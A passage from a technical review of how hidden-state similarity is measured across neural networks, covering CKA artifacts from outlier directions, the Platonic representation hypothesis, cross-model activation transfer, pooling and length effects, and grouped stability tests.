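In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced the direction to a small group of pictures. Most pictures had small values along it, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. The pictures with these large values all had blue backgrounds in one training run of a 164-layer ResNet and white backgrounds in another run of the same design. Leaving out the 10% of pictures with the largest values removed the square in all three runs examined, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough.

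A calculation shows how this produces both effects. Suppose that in each of two layers of one network, one direction accounts for half of the variance and separates the same 5% of pictures from the rest. The other half of each layer's variance is spread evenly over 100 directions that the two layers do not share. The linear CKA between the layers is then 0.99. Now suppose the main direction in a second network separates a different 5% of the pictures, with no overlap. The squared correlation between the two networks' main directions is (0.05/0.95)², or about 0.003. If nothing else matches, the linear CKA between the networks is also about 0.003. Linear CKA is therefore close to 1 within each network and close to 0 between them, even though both networks respond strongly to background colour.

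The 2022 paper confirmed the role of colour by filling images with the colour of a single background pixel. These single-colour images produced even larger hidden states than the pictures they came from, and the colour that had this effect differed between networks. Varying the colours of the pictures during training reduced the square. A penalty on the first principal direction removed it without hurting accuracy on new pictures.

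These findings are several years old and concern image classifiers, but the same arithmetic applies to any linear CKA heat map. As the previous section described, one or two directions hold most of the variance in the middle layers of some language models. If those directions persist from layer to layer, the heat map will have a bright square even if the remaining directions change. Redrawing the map without the top direction, and again without the most extreme inputs, shows how much of the square depends on each.

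### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The most discussed claim about similarity between models is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, networks trained for different purposes and on different kinds of data converge toward a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. The name refers to Plato's view that visible things are imperfect copies of ideal forms. In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, Mineault (2026) explains that the idea is appealing because a dense enough sample of reality may be compatible with only one geometry, whereas networks trained on small or unrepresentative datasets each have their own blind spots.

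The original evidence was the trend between language and vision models described in an earlier section, and the finding that more capable vision models were more similar to each other. Huh and colleagues also speculated that the brain's visual system is another example of this similarity, because image networks can predict much of the activity of neurons deep in the visual cortex. Mineault mentions later work that aligned separately trained text and image representations without matched pairs. But in the calibrated re-analysis in the previous section, the trend between language and vision models largely disappeared for overall arrangement and remained for nearest neighbours.

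For the hypothesis to be true, current models must be similar and models must become more similar as they improve. Most later studies address only the first condition.

Similarity between models can also come from a shared design. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a rival explanation for its own results. The study found that CKA between middle layers depended less on the company or the training data than on whether a model reads text only from left to right or attends to the whole text at once. Results for nearest-neighbour overlap were inconclusive. In a harder test that disguised synonyms with different wording, a signal of shared meaning was robust in only one of four models.

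Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) give more support to the hypothesis in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*. They looked at the vectors from one input's hidden state to another's, and found that a single rotation or reflection substantially preserved these vectors across 44 vision and language models. Part of each model's representation had no linear match in the others, and they interpret this part as capabilities specific to that model.

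### How closely sixteen language models agree

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) is the most detailed study of the properties of text on which language models agree. It covers 16 open models. Eight, including BERT and RoBERTa, process the whole text at once, and the other eight process it from left to right. The left-to-right models are two versions of GPT-2 and six newer models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to about 7 billion parameters. For each sentence, Wu and Khosla averaged the hidden states of all its tokens at the second-to-last layer.

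Their main measure is RSA with rank correlation, where the distance between two sentences is one minus the correlation between their hidden states. On 10,000 sentences from the web, the average score was about 0.53.

To find out whether models also agree about sentences that are close together, they added weights to the rank correlation:

$$\text{NW-RSA} = \frac{\sum W_{ij}\,\tilde u_{ij}\,\tilde v_{ij}}{\sqrt{\left(\sum W_{ij}\,\tilde u_{ij}^2\right)\left(\sum W_{ij}\,\tilde v_{ij}^2\right)}}$$

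Here $\tilde u_{ij}$ and $\tilde v_{ij}$ are the ranks of the distance between sentences i and j in the two models, minus their weighted averages. In one version, the weight $W_{ij}$ is 1 if either sentence is among the other's k nearest neighbours in at least one of the models, and 0 otherwise. The score was about 0.10 with k at 0.5% of the sentences and about 0.31 with k at 20%. The broad layout of the sentences is therefore much more similar between the models than the distances between close sentences are.

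The score of 0.10 shows considerable local agreement, because the expected score for unrelated models is about −0.6 when neighbourhoods are very small. That expected score is negative because a pair counts if it is close in either model, so unrelated models would have many pairs that are close in one and at a random distance in the other. Wu and Khosla also used weights that fall gradually with distance in both models. Unrelated models would score about 0 with those weights, and the results followed the same pattern, so the gap between local and global agreement does not depend on the first weighting. Part of the gap may still arise because distances among close sentences span a narrower range, so the same amount of noise lowers the correlation more.

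### Agreement inside groups of related sentences

A set of web sentences mixes many topics, so models might agree only because they all separate topics such as sport and cooking. Wu and Khosla therefore built five collections of related sentences, which they call linguistic equivalence classes. Each class has 150 groups, each with one anchor and 50 neighbours that share a particular property with it. They computed RSA between each pair of models using only the 50 neighbours in each group, then averaged over groups and pairs of models. They used the 150 anchors for comparison.

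| Class | What stays the same in a group | What varies | Average RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The task or the correct answer | Phrasing and framing | 0.52 |
| Semantic | What the sentence asserts | Words and grammar | 0.50 |
| Anchors only | Nothing in particular | Everything | 0.48 |
| Discourse | The surrounding context | The sentence within it | 0.46 |
| Entity | The relation described | Who or what it involves | 0.44 |
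| Syntactic | The grammatical form | Content words and meaning | 0.33 |

In four of the five classes, agreement between the models was about as high within groups as across the anchors, so similar encoding of topic cannot explain all of it. The syntactic class also ranked lowest under Procrustes and linear regression.

The 50 sentences in a semantic group all have the same meaning, so the distances between them can reflect only differences in wording, grammar, length or style. The score of 0.50 in the semantic class therefore shows agreement between models on these differences, not on meaning. The low score in the syntactic class fits this reading. Its sentences differ in content, as the anchors do, but share one grammatical form, and agreement drops by almost a third. Differences in form may therefore contribute a good deal to models' scores on ordinary text.

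These scores compare one model with another, not an anchor with its variants. Two models could both place a paraphrase far from the original sentence and still score well if they arranged the paraphrases in the same way. So the equivalence classes do not show that any model's hidden states stay stable when someone rewords a sentence.

The quality of the groups depends on language models too. One DeepSeek model wrote the sentences and a stronger one checked them. Automatic rules also rejected sets with repetitive wording. For example, a semantic group needed at least 12 different three-word openings. The process discarded at least 29,780 sentences, more than half of them from the syntactic class. Wu and Khosla checked ten random examples per class by hand and found no errors, but that is a small sample of the 750 groups.

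### Which changes reduce the agreement

To find out what the agreement rests on, Wu and Khosla gave one model the original sentences and compared it with a second model that received altered versions. The measure, counterfactual RSA, is the rank correlation between

$$d\big(f_A(x_i), f_A(x_j)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad d\big(f_B(x_i), f_B(g(x_j))\big), \qquad i \neq j$$

where d is the distance, $f_A$ and $f_B$ give the two models' hidden states, and g makes the alteration. If the alteration removes something the agreement depends on, the score falls below ordinary RSA.

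One study tested four kinds of change, each with 750 pairs of sentences. Three barely affected the score: swapping who did what ("The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor"), changing the grammatical structure, and reversing the order of two sentences. Changes to the logic, such as replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle" with "A person is riding the bicycle", lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.18.

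The models may still represent who advised whom, even though swapping the roles has little effect on the score. The measure compares distances between different items in the set. If swapping the president and the doctor moves a hidden state only a little relative to its distance from sentences on other subjects, the score will hardly change, even if later layers can easily distinguish the two versions. Averaging over tokens may shrink the movement further. The large effect of logic also partly reflects vocabulary, because "nobody" and "a person" are different words, while the role swap keeps every word. Wu and Khosla point out that the effect grows through the middle layers, which differences in vocabulary alone would not explain. They also acknowledge that one alteration can change several properties at once.

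A test on another 750 sentences compared rewording with scrambling. When both models received intact sentences, RSA was 0.47. It fell to 0.44 when one model received paraphrases, to 0.22 when that model received the same words in random order, and to 0.21 when it received shuffled lists of content words. In the first layer, however, scrambled sentences gave a higher RSA than paraphrases. The early layers thus seem to reflect mainly which words are present, while sentence structure matters more in later layers.

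In a final experiment, both models received the same unusual text. The similarity score was 0.38 for lists of real words, 0.34 for sentences with invented content words, and 0.31 for lists of invented words. Replacing a single word with an invented one left the score at about 0.48. The score for lists of invented words is almost as high as the score within the syntactic class, even though those lists have no meaning. Some of that similarity may come from spelling, length or the way the models split words into tokens. Testing untrained copies of the models would help to show how much of it depends on learning.

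All the texts are in English, and even the largest of the 16 models is small by current standards. The scores are also averages over very different pairs of models, such as two encoders or an encoder and a newer Llama model, so they cannot be used to estimate how closely two of today's leading models would match.

### Moving a hidden state from one model to another

A similarity score cannot show whether one model could use another's hidden states. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly with 12 language models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 27 billion parameters.

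In one example, a model (the recipient) completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". The researchers then replace its hidden state for "Germany" with a transformed hidden state for "France" from another model (the donor), and the recipient answers "Paris". The test relies on an account of how language models recall facts, in which early and middle layers build a representation of the subject and later layers use it like a key to look up the answer. Only the key comes from the donor, so the recipient's later layers have to produce the answer.

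The transformation is a rotation, which may include a reflection, and one change of scale:

$$\hat z_B = \mu_B + sR\,(z_A - \mu_A), \qquad s = \frac{\lVert Z_B \rVert_F}{\lVert Z_A \rVert_F}$$

Here $z_A$ is the donor's hidden state, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two models' average hidden states, and $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ are their centered activation matrices. $R$ is the rotation from orthogonal Procrustes, and $s$ scales the donor's hidden states to the same overall spread as the recipient's.

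For each of 20 pairs of models, the procedure had four steps:

1. Select the facts that both models recall, from 8,800 facts covering 16 relations such as capitals and authors.
2. Split them by subject, so that no subject used to fit the rotation appears in the final test.
3. Fit the rotation on fewer than 5,000 facts, and choose the layer in each model that works best on a separate validation set.
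4. Swap hidden states for the test facts and count how often the recipient gives the donor's answer.

The median success rate was 41%, with a range of 34% to 46%. Inserting the recipient's own hidden state for "France" succeeded in a median of 55% of cases, which is the realistic ceiling. It is probably no higher because the swap changes one hidden state at one layer, while traces of "Germany" remain elsewhere in the network. Controls such as random rotations, or rotations fitted to shuffled data, succeeded in at most 2.2% of cases.

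The success did not depend on the models coming from the same family. Based on the results for individual pairs, the nine pairs within a family averaged 42% and the eleven pairs across families averaged 40%, each about three quarters of its ceiling.

### Why this tests more than a similarity score

Linear CKA and Procrustes distance summarise how well two arrangements match overall, so they can show a close match even if the small difference between "France" and "Germany" is lost. Here the rotation had to preserve that difference well enough for later layers to act on it, and had to do so for subjects not used to fit the rotation.

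In McCann's experiment with copies of a small model, a sparse autoencoder trained on one copy worked on another only after a rotation, even though the standard comparison had matched 98% of the features in the two copies' autoencoders. A high score on this comparison therefore does not guarantee that an autoencoder trained on one copy will work directly on another.

Cheng and colleagues' comparison with other transformations makes the same point.

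| Transformation | Pairs where it beat the rotation | No significant difference | Pairs where it did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, rescaled | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Rotation after whitening | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| Small trained neural network | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Ridge regression | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Rotation with least-squares scale | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Wasserstein Procrustes | 0 | 4 | 16 |

The least-squares version uses the same rotation but chooses the scale that brings the hidden states closest to the recipient's on the training facts. It fits better by that measure than the version Cheng and colleagues chose, but it never worked better and usually worked worse. This may be because the least-squares scale equals s multiplied by the Procrustes cosine between the two models, so it shrinks the hidden states towards the average more when the match is poorer. With a cosine of 0.6, they would have 60%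 of their normal spread. Ridge regression also shrinks its predictions, and rescaling them removed most of its disadvantage. A transformation can therefore bring hidden states closer to the recipient's and still make them less useful to it.

A rotation was enough in *Plato's Key*, even though rotations cannot stretch or squash any direction. Theoretical results summarised in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) guarantee less. They show that the representations of separately trained models must match only up to an invertible linear map, which may stretch some directions and squash others, when the models are trained with standard next-token prediction. The same paper reports a similar result to that of *Plato's Key* between language and vision: a single rotation fitted on words also mapped other directions between the two, and these directions could steer models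 in both domains.

Two further findings suggest that the models share a fairly compact structure. Rotating hidden states from model A to C through B kept a median of 99% of the direct rotation's success, and a rotation limited to 256 principal directions per model kept 74%. A rotated hidden state also led recipients to produce 18% of what Cheng and colleagues call dark memories, facts that a model stores but fails to recall. They infer that a model can fail to recall a fact it stores because it represents the subject badly. This inference holds only if the donor's hidden state did not already contain the answer.

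### What factual recall leaves open

Factual recall is a narrow test. Each question involves one subject and one relation, and both models can already answer it. The hidden state mainly has to identify the right country or book, and the recipient model can then produce the answer. Success shows that the models arrange such subjects in compatible ways at the chosen layers, but not that they carry out an argument, plan or computation in the same way. Models with similar hidden states can reason differently.

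Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tested whether a linear map between hidden states could pass an intermediate step of a multi-step problem from a model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million. The map fitted well, but the transfer did not work. Both models are very small, so the result may not hold for larger ones, but it shows again that a good fit between hidden states does not guarantee that a model can use the mapped states.

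*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (Trask, 2026) draws a much broader conclusion from *Plato's Key*. It argues that networks are converging on the same neurons, that companies are therefore paying billions of dollars for copies of roughly the same AI, and that progress will probably level off once models run out of new concepts. The experiment does not support the claim about neurons. The hidden states had to be rotated before the recipient could use them, and a general rotation mixes all the units, so the models share an arrangement of subjects rather than individual neurons. The 41% success rate on facts that both models know also cannot be used to estimate how much of their knowledge or ability overlaps.

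The experiment also does not test whether models converge as they grow. Seven of the 20 pairs had Llama-3.1-8B as the recipient, with donors of about 2 to 27 billion parameters. The success rate was 35% with the largest donor, the lowest of the seven, 38% with the smallest, and highest, at 46%, with a donor of 9 billion parameters. Each pair used its own set of facts, and seven donors are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

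## Choosing which hidden states to compare: tokens, pooling and text length

A similarity score needs two activation matrices with matching rows. Changing the input makes this hard because a rewording, a translation or a typo usually changes the number of tokens. If the anchor has 12 tokens and the variant has 15, pairing their hidden states one by one requires a rule.

One solution is to reduce each text to a single vector, so 500 anchors and their 500 variants give two matrices with 500 rows each. The other is to keep tokens as rows and compare one anchor with one variant at a time, which requires matching their tokens.

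### What each choice keeps and loses

Most current language models process text from left to right, so a token's hidden state can depend only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's hidden state can therefore reflect the whole text. But the model uses that hidden state to predict the next token, so the state also depends heavily on how the text ends. In tests of Qwen2.5-14B, *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) found that the last token gave 91% accuracy at predicting the next token, compared with 54% for an average over all tokens. The average was better for judging sentence similarity, scoring 0.58 against 0.29.

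The gap is often smaller. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 ways of turning a passage into one vector, using three models and 17 concepts such as academic tone. A classifier scored 0.764 with the last token and 0.780 with the best method, where guessing scores 0.5. The last token's score also varied more between models, by 0.026, compared with less than 0.009 for the plain average. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also found the last token unstable in some left-to-right models.

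Averaging hidden states across tokens loses much of the information about word order, which can change a study's conclusions. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 on pairs of sentences with the same grammatical pattern but different meanings. When they joined the hidden states of the last six tokens end to end, a neighbour-based similarity score stayed above 0.7 in every layer. Averaging the six states lowered the score in every layer, though it stayed above 0.4. For paraphrases, which often use a different word order, averaging raised the score.

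In a left-to-right model, an average of hidden states also depends on where the input changes. Hidden states before the change stay the same, so changing the second token can affect nearly every term in the average, while changing the last token affects only one. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) confirmed this for pairs of inputs that differ only at the end. The difference between their averages was the last-token difference divided by the number of tokens, so the same last-token difference shifts the average five times less in a 50-token text than in a 10-token text.

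The first token can cause a bigger problem. When *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* averaged over all tokens, almost any two words, even random pairs, had a cosine of about 1.000 because the first token's hidden state was so large. Leaving that token out fixed this. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found values of about 2,600 in a LLaMA2-7B layer where the median was 0.2.

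Centering does not fully remove this effect when texts differ in length. A first-token value of 2,000 adds 200 to the average of a 10-token text and 100 to the average of a 20-token text. After centering, the direction with the most variance may therefore mainly reflect text length. If variants are about as long as their anchors, linear CKA could be close to 1 for this reason alone.

Matching individual tokens avoids averaging, but it only works for tokens that have a counterpart in the other text, which are often the ones that changed least.

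A fixed probe token avoids several of these problems. The researcher adds the same phrase, such as "The meaning of this text is", to the end of every text and takes the hidden state at the phrase's last token. Anchors and variants then end with the same token, whose hidden state can depend on everything before it. There is some evidence that a neutral phrase can carry information about the preceding text. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, adding "Let me recall what I know" after a prompt with an image caption made Qwen3-14B's hidden states match representations of the images much more closely, although the phrase contains nothing about the image. The result may depend on the phrase, so it is worth trying two or three.

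### Why longer texts look more alike

Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, show that averaging over more tokens can raise cosine similarity whatever the texts contain. The hidden states in a layer usually share a common direction, so even unrelated ones have a positive cosine. Mitra and Kumar model each hidden state as this shared part μ plus random noise. Averaging n hidden states leaves μ unchanged but shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so the averages of longer texts lie closer to μ and to each other. For two unrelated texts with m and n tokens, the expected cosine is approximately

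$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \rho/m}\,\sqrt{1 + \rho/n}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}$$

Here d is the number of features and σ² is the variance of the noise in each, so ρ measures the size of the noise relative to the shared part. In Mitra and Kumar's simulation, ρ is about 41. Two unrelated texts then have an expected cosine of 0.20 if each has 10 tokens, 0.71 if each has 100, and 0.96 if each has 1,000. Real tokens are not independent, so the noise should shrink more slowly with length in real texts.

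Mitra and Kumar tested the effect in real models on 164 programming problems, each solved in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. They defined Python proximity as Python's average similarity to the other languages minus the average similarity among those languages. In four code models, the ratio of the shortest solution's length to the longest explained between 52% and 75% of the variance in Python proximity. The depth of the programs' syntax and the share of tokens in common explained almost no additional variance. For translated sentences in Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained 23% of the variance in cosine similarity for English and French, and 33% for English and German.

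A regression cannot show that length causes the effect, since a solution that is much longer in Java than in Python may also differ more in structure. Liu and Shu (2026) tested length more directly in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* by cutting the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and measuring the average cosine between comments. In DeBERTa-v3, a model that processes the whole text at once, the average cosine rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. Of two models trained for sentence similarity, one showed a larger rise, from 0.452 to 0.612, and the other stayed nearly flat. Subtracting the average vector did not remove the effect in DeBERTa, where the cosine was then 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150.

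The length effect is therefore real, but Python's short programs seem to make it look less similar to other languages, not unusually close to them as Mitra and Kumar argue. Under their own formula, a shorter text has a noisier average, which lowers the expected cosine. With the ρ from their simulation, a 100-token Python program and an unrelated 150-token Java program have an expected cosine of 0.75, compared with 0.79 for two unrelated 150-token programs. The regression results are consistent with the formula, since Python proximity was highest when the lengths were most similar. Length differences can distort the evidence for claims that models process other programming languages through Python, but Python's shorter programs would tend to hide such a pattern.

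Similarity can also depend on text length when using a single token. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, Mitra and Kumar found that length explained 21% of the variance in similarity when they used the end-of-text token and less than 1% when they averaged over tokens.

### Does CKA at shared tokens solve the problem?

Mitra and Kumar propose replacing the cosine between averages with linear CKA computed on individual tokens. For each pair of texts, they find the tokens that appear in both, stack their hidden states as matching rows, and average the scores over the middle layers. They require at least three shared tokens for the translated sentences. The table shows how much of the variance in each similarity score length ratio explains, along with the average CKA.

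| Model and texts | Explained by length: cosine | Explained by length: CKA | Average CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, Python and others | 76% | under 0.1% | 0.65 |
| CodeLlama-7B-Python, Python and others | 79% | under 0.1% | 0.52 |
| CodeLlama-13B, Python and others | 73% | 5% | 0.997 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Python and others | 60% | 1% | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B, English and French | 23% | under 0.1% | 0.9997 |
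| Mistral-7B, English and German | 33% | 0.6% | 0.9997 |

Mitra and Kumar take the high averages as evidence that models represent different languages in similar ways. The Mistral-7B results are weak evidence for this and for the claim that CKA is independent of length. Nearly every sentence pair scores about 0.9997, which leaves almost no variation for length to explain.

A score this high could easily arise without any shared meaning. With three rows and 4,096 features, the chance-level formula from an earlier section gives 0.999 for unrelated hidden states that vary equally in every direction. Mitra and Kumar also may not have centered the hidden states, in which case the shared part μ could push the score towards 1. Their printed CKA formula has no centering step, and they describe their measure as sensitive to shifts, which centered linear CKA is not.

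A single token can have the same effect even with centering. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that the first token's hidden state becomes so large in the middle layers that one direction accounts for nearly all of a text's activation matrix. Mitra and Kumar average over these layers. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that the huge values in Mistral-7B occur at the start-of-text marker if there is one, and otherwise at the first delimiter, such as a full stop. English and French sentences often share both tokens, and such a shared outlier can by itself bring ordinary linear CKA close to 1, as described earlier.

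This might also explain the gap between the two sizes of CodeLlama, which are both built on Llama 2. Sun and colleagues found huge values on the first token in both LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA2-7B, and in the 7B model also on the first full stop or newline. In the 7B CodeLlama, the matching procedure could therefore pair a newline with huge values in one program with an ordinary newline in the other. If the first token is an outlier in both programs but this newline is an outlier in only one, linear CKA falls to about 0.5, however similar the remaining tokens are. A mixture of such program pairs and well-matched ones could average 0.65. This is a guess, but it seems more plausible than a large difference in how the two models relate Python to Java.

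The most informative check is to repeat the calculation with mismatched texts, such as an English sentence and the French translation of a different sentence. If those pairs also score about 0.9997, the score is not evidence of shared meaning. A second check is to center the hidden states, remove the first token, the delimiters and any other row with an unusually large norm, and see whether the score stays high. This check should use debiased CKA on texts with many shared tokens, because with only three rows, debiasing sets every entry of the Gram matrix to zero.

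Shuffling the tokens within one text would not reveal that a high score depends on a single token. If one of 20 tokens is an outlier in both sets of hidden states, a shuffle that moves it lowers the score from nearly 1 to about 0.003, so the original score would look highly significant.

### What a typo does to token positions

Suppose a tokeniser gives each word in "The museum opens at nine today" one token. If someone types "musuem" instead, the tokeniser may split the unfamiliar word into three pieces, so the sentence has eight tokens instead of six. Cutting both versions to six tokens gives these pairs:

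| Position | Original | With typo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | The |
| 2 | museum | mus |
| 3 | opens | u |
| 4 | at | em |
| 5 | nine | opens |
| 6 | today | at |

The matrices now have the same size, but only the first row still corresponds to the same word in both. The score would be low even if the model recognised the misspelt word perfectly and every later word had the same hidden state as before.

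Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out this problem in their own experiments in *How Perturbations Propagate*, which cut every text to 128 tokens. Replacing individual tokens or shuffling them did not change the token count, but typos, random character changes, word replacements and synonyms could. For these four types of change, the CKA scores combine any real change in the hidden states with the mismatch between tokens.

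A better method is to match whole words and compare the last token of each, pairing "em" with "museum" and "opens" with "opens". This relies on the model assembling split words at their last token. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) tested this by splitting words that normally have one token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". From layer 8 onwards, the hidden state of the last piece usually identified the whole word, with accuracy peaking above 80% at layer 15. In earlier layers, the last piece may not yet represent the whole word, so a low similarity score there is hard to interpret. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) notes that this kind of test covers only words that have a single-token form, so longer or rarer words may behave differently.

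### A default for each kind of change

The last token of the full prompt is the natural choice for studying whether an edit of any kind will change the model's next token. For questions about the text as a whole, the defaults below follow from the evidence above, but they have not been tested in a direct comparison.

| Change to the input | Hidden states to compare | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One token replaced by another | The same positions, from the edit onwards | Positions still match, and in a left-to-right model the earlier hidden states are identical |
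| Typo or misspelling | The last token of each word, matched word by word | The number of tokens per word changes, but the words still correspond |
| Synonym or paraphrase | A probe token, with an average that leaves out the first token as a second result | Few tokens may match, and the two methods have different weaknesses |
| Translation | A probe token, with the phrase in the same language for both texts | The tokens that match are often just names, numbers and punctuation |
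| Reordered words or sentences | A probe token | Averaging can hide the effect of order |
| Renamed variable | Unrenamed tokens matched by their place in the code, and a probe token | Matching shows where the change spreads, and the probe reflects the whole program |
| Added or removed text | A probe token | An average would include the extra tokens |

Any result based on averages also needs a check for length. One option is to keep anchors and variants close in length, as Agarwal did by allowing matched passages to differ by at most 25 tokens. Another is to run a placebo test, as Liu and Shu did, by replacing each text with a random one of about the same length and repeating the analysis. In their Reddit data, the placebo reproduced 81% of an apparent difference between conservative and liberal users.

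## Grouped scores: testing whether hidden states stay stable

*Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* cites recent work showing that a left-to-right transformer almost surely gives two different prompts different hidden states. A useful stability test therefore checks whether a paraphrase changes a hidden state less than some other edit does. To test this with grouped scores, researchers compute similarity within input groups (an anchor and its variants) or within one transformation family at a time, and compare the result with a control.

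### The procedure

1. Choose the property that the changes must preserve, and decide how to check it.
2. Write the anchors, with several on each topic.
3. Make the variants, one transformation family at a time.
4. For every variant, write a control that changes the property but edits about as much of the text.
5. Extract the hidden states of anchors, variants and controls at every layer, using the same token or average for all three.
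6. Score each layer, separately for each family and for its controls.
7. Average within each family and subtract the score of its controls.
8. Resample whole groups to find out how uncertain the result is.

An invented group for two families might look like this:

| Role | Text | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | The nurse called the doctor before lunch | |
| Synonym variant | The nurse phoned the doctor before lunch | One word |
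| Control for the synonym | The nurse avoided the doctor before lunch | One word |
| Reordered variant | Before lunch the nurse called the doctor | Same words, new order |
| Control for the reordering | The doctor called the nurse before lunch | Same words, new order |

Step 1 is easiest for symbolic changes, because the rule that makes the variant can guarantee the property. *Caliper* (2026) replaces the variable names in causal reasoning problems with placeholders, which leaves the causal graph, the probabilities, the question and the correct answer unchanged. *LGMT* (2026) renames the objects and predicates in logic problems. This preserves what follows from the premises as long as the renaming covers every occurrence and uses a name that isn't already in the problem. Renaming Ann to Bob in a problem that already has a Bob would merge two people and could change the answer. Paraphrases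 have no such guarantee, so someone has to check them.

The controls in step 4 matter because shared wording alone makes hidden states similar. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compared pairs that share a word form with pairs that share a meaning, in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. The pairs that shared a word form consistently had higher cosine similarity. If a synonym variant shares six of its seven words with the anchor and the only comparison is a random sentence, a model that represents only words would look stable. Wu and Khosla controlled for this by comparing paraphrased sentences with scrambled ones, which keep all the words.

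Step 8 resamples whole groups because the variants of one anchor are not independent. Suppose 100 anchors have ten paraphrases each, and the scores of two paraphrases of the same anchor have a correlation of 0.5. The average of the 1,000 scores is then only as precise as an average of 1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 182, independent scores. Resampling individual sentences would give a standard error less than half its true size.

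The usual bootstrap, which draws groups with replacement, works for averages but inflates CKA. Some groups appear twice in each sample, and the two copies of an input match perfectly in both activation matrices. Debiasing does not remove this inflation, because the matching entries lie off the diagonal of the Gram matrix. For 500 inputs and 4,096 features that vary equally in every direction, unrelated layers would have a debiased CKA of about 0 in the original sample and about 0.89 in the bootstrap samples. A safer method is to draw random halves of the groups without replacement. The standard deviation across halves is roughly the standard error for the full set. Acevedo and colleagues drew halves of their sentences this way only five times, which gives a rough estimate, and a few hundred draws would be better.

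### Matched CKA

The simplest grouped score compares the anchors with their variants from one family:

$$M_f(\ell) = \mathrm{CKA}\big(A_\ell,\ V_\ell^{f}\big)$$

Row i of $A_\ell$ is the hidden state of anchor i at layer ℓ, and row i of $V_\ell^{f}$ is the hidden state of its variant from family f. If each anchor has five paraphrases, computing five scores and averaging them is better than repeating every anchor's row five times. Repeating the rows would also raise the score when the paraphrases' hidden states are close to each other, which is separate from whether they are close to the anchor's.

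Chan and colleagues used matched CKA to compare clean with altered texts, leaving out the embedding layer because it directly reflects the changed tokens. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) applied matched CKA to abstract rules, each written in two vocabularies with no tokens in common, so a high score cannot come from shared words. The paper computed CKA with an RBF kernel on the hidden states at the last position. The two versions of a rule might still share a length or layout, so a strict baseline would shuffle the pairs only among rules that are similar in both.

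Because CKA centers each matrix separately, it misses any shift that all the variants have in common. Take four anchors at the corners of a square and add (10, 0) to each to get its variant:

| Anchor | Variant | Distance to own anchor | Nearest anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (11, 1) | 10 | (1, 1), its own |
| (1, −1) | (11, −1) | 10 | (1, −1), its own |
| (−1, 1) | (9, 1) | 10 | (1, 1), at distance 8 |
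| (−1, −1) | (9, −1) | 10 | (1, −1), at distance 8 |

The variants form the same square as the anchors, so matched CKA is 1, but half of the variants lie nearest to the wrong anchor. A classifier that tests whether the first unit is positive would split the anchors into two pairs but put all the variants in one class.

Real transformations could easily cause a shift like this. For example, translating every sentence into French might move all the hidden states in one direction that encodes the language. The shift is easy to report next to the CKA score, as the distance between the average anchor and the average variant divided by the anchors' typical distance from their own average. In the earlier example, this is 10/1.41, or about 7.

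### Similarity within and between groups

A score based on the positions of the hidden states can detect such a shift. It subtracts the average similarity between anchors and other anchors' variants from the average similarity between anchors and their own variants:

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s(a_i, v_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} s(a_i, v_j)$$

Here N is the number of groups, $a_i$ is the hidden state of anchor i, $v_i$ is that of its variant, and s is a similarity such as the cosine. If a distance is used instead, the two terms swap. In the example, the average distance from a variant to its own anchor is 10, and the average distance to the other anchors is 10.13, so on average the variants are barely closer to their own anchors than to the others.

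The choice of s can determine what the score detects. *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* found that raw distances between prompts generally grow from layer to layer, mainly because the hidden states get longer. This happened for meaningful, unrelated and random prompts. Centering the hidden states and then taking the cosine revealed differences in topic and meaning. For a stability test, the centering should subtract the same average from anchors and variants, because subtracting a separate average from each set would again hide a shift common to all the variants.

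The between-group term has a weakness of its own, since most other anchors are about something else. A model could get a high G just by keeping topics apart. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, used a stricter comparison, in which each anchor has a paraphrase $v_i$ and a distractor $c_i$ that shares much of the anchor's wording but has a different meaning. A triplet counts as a success if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

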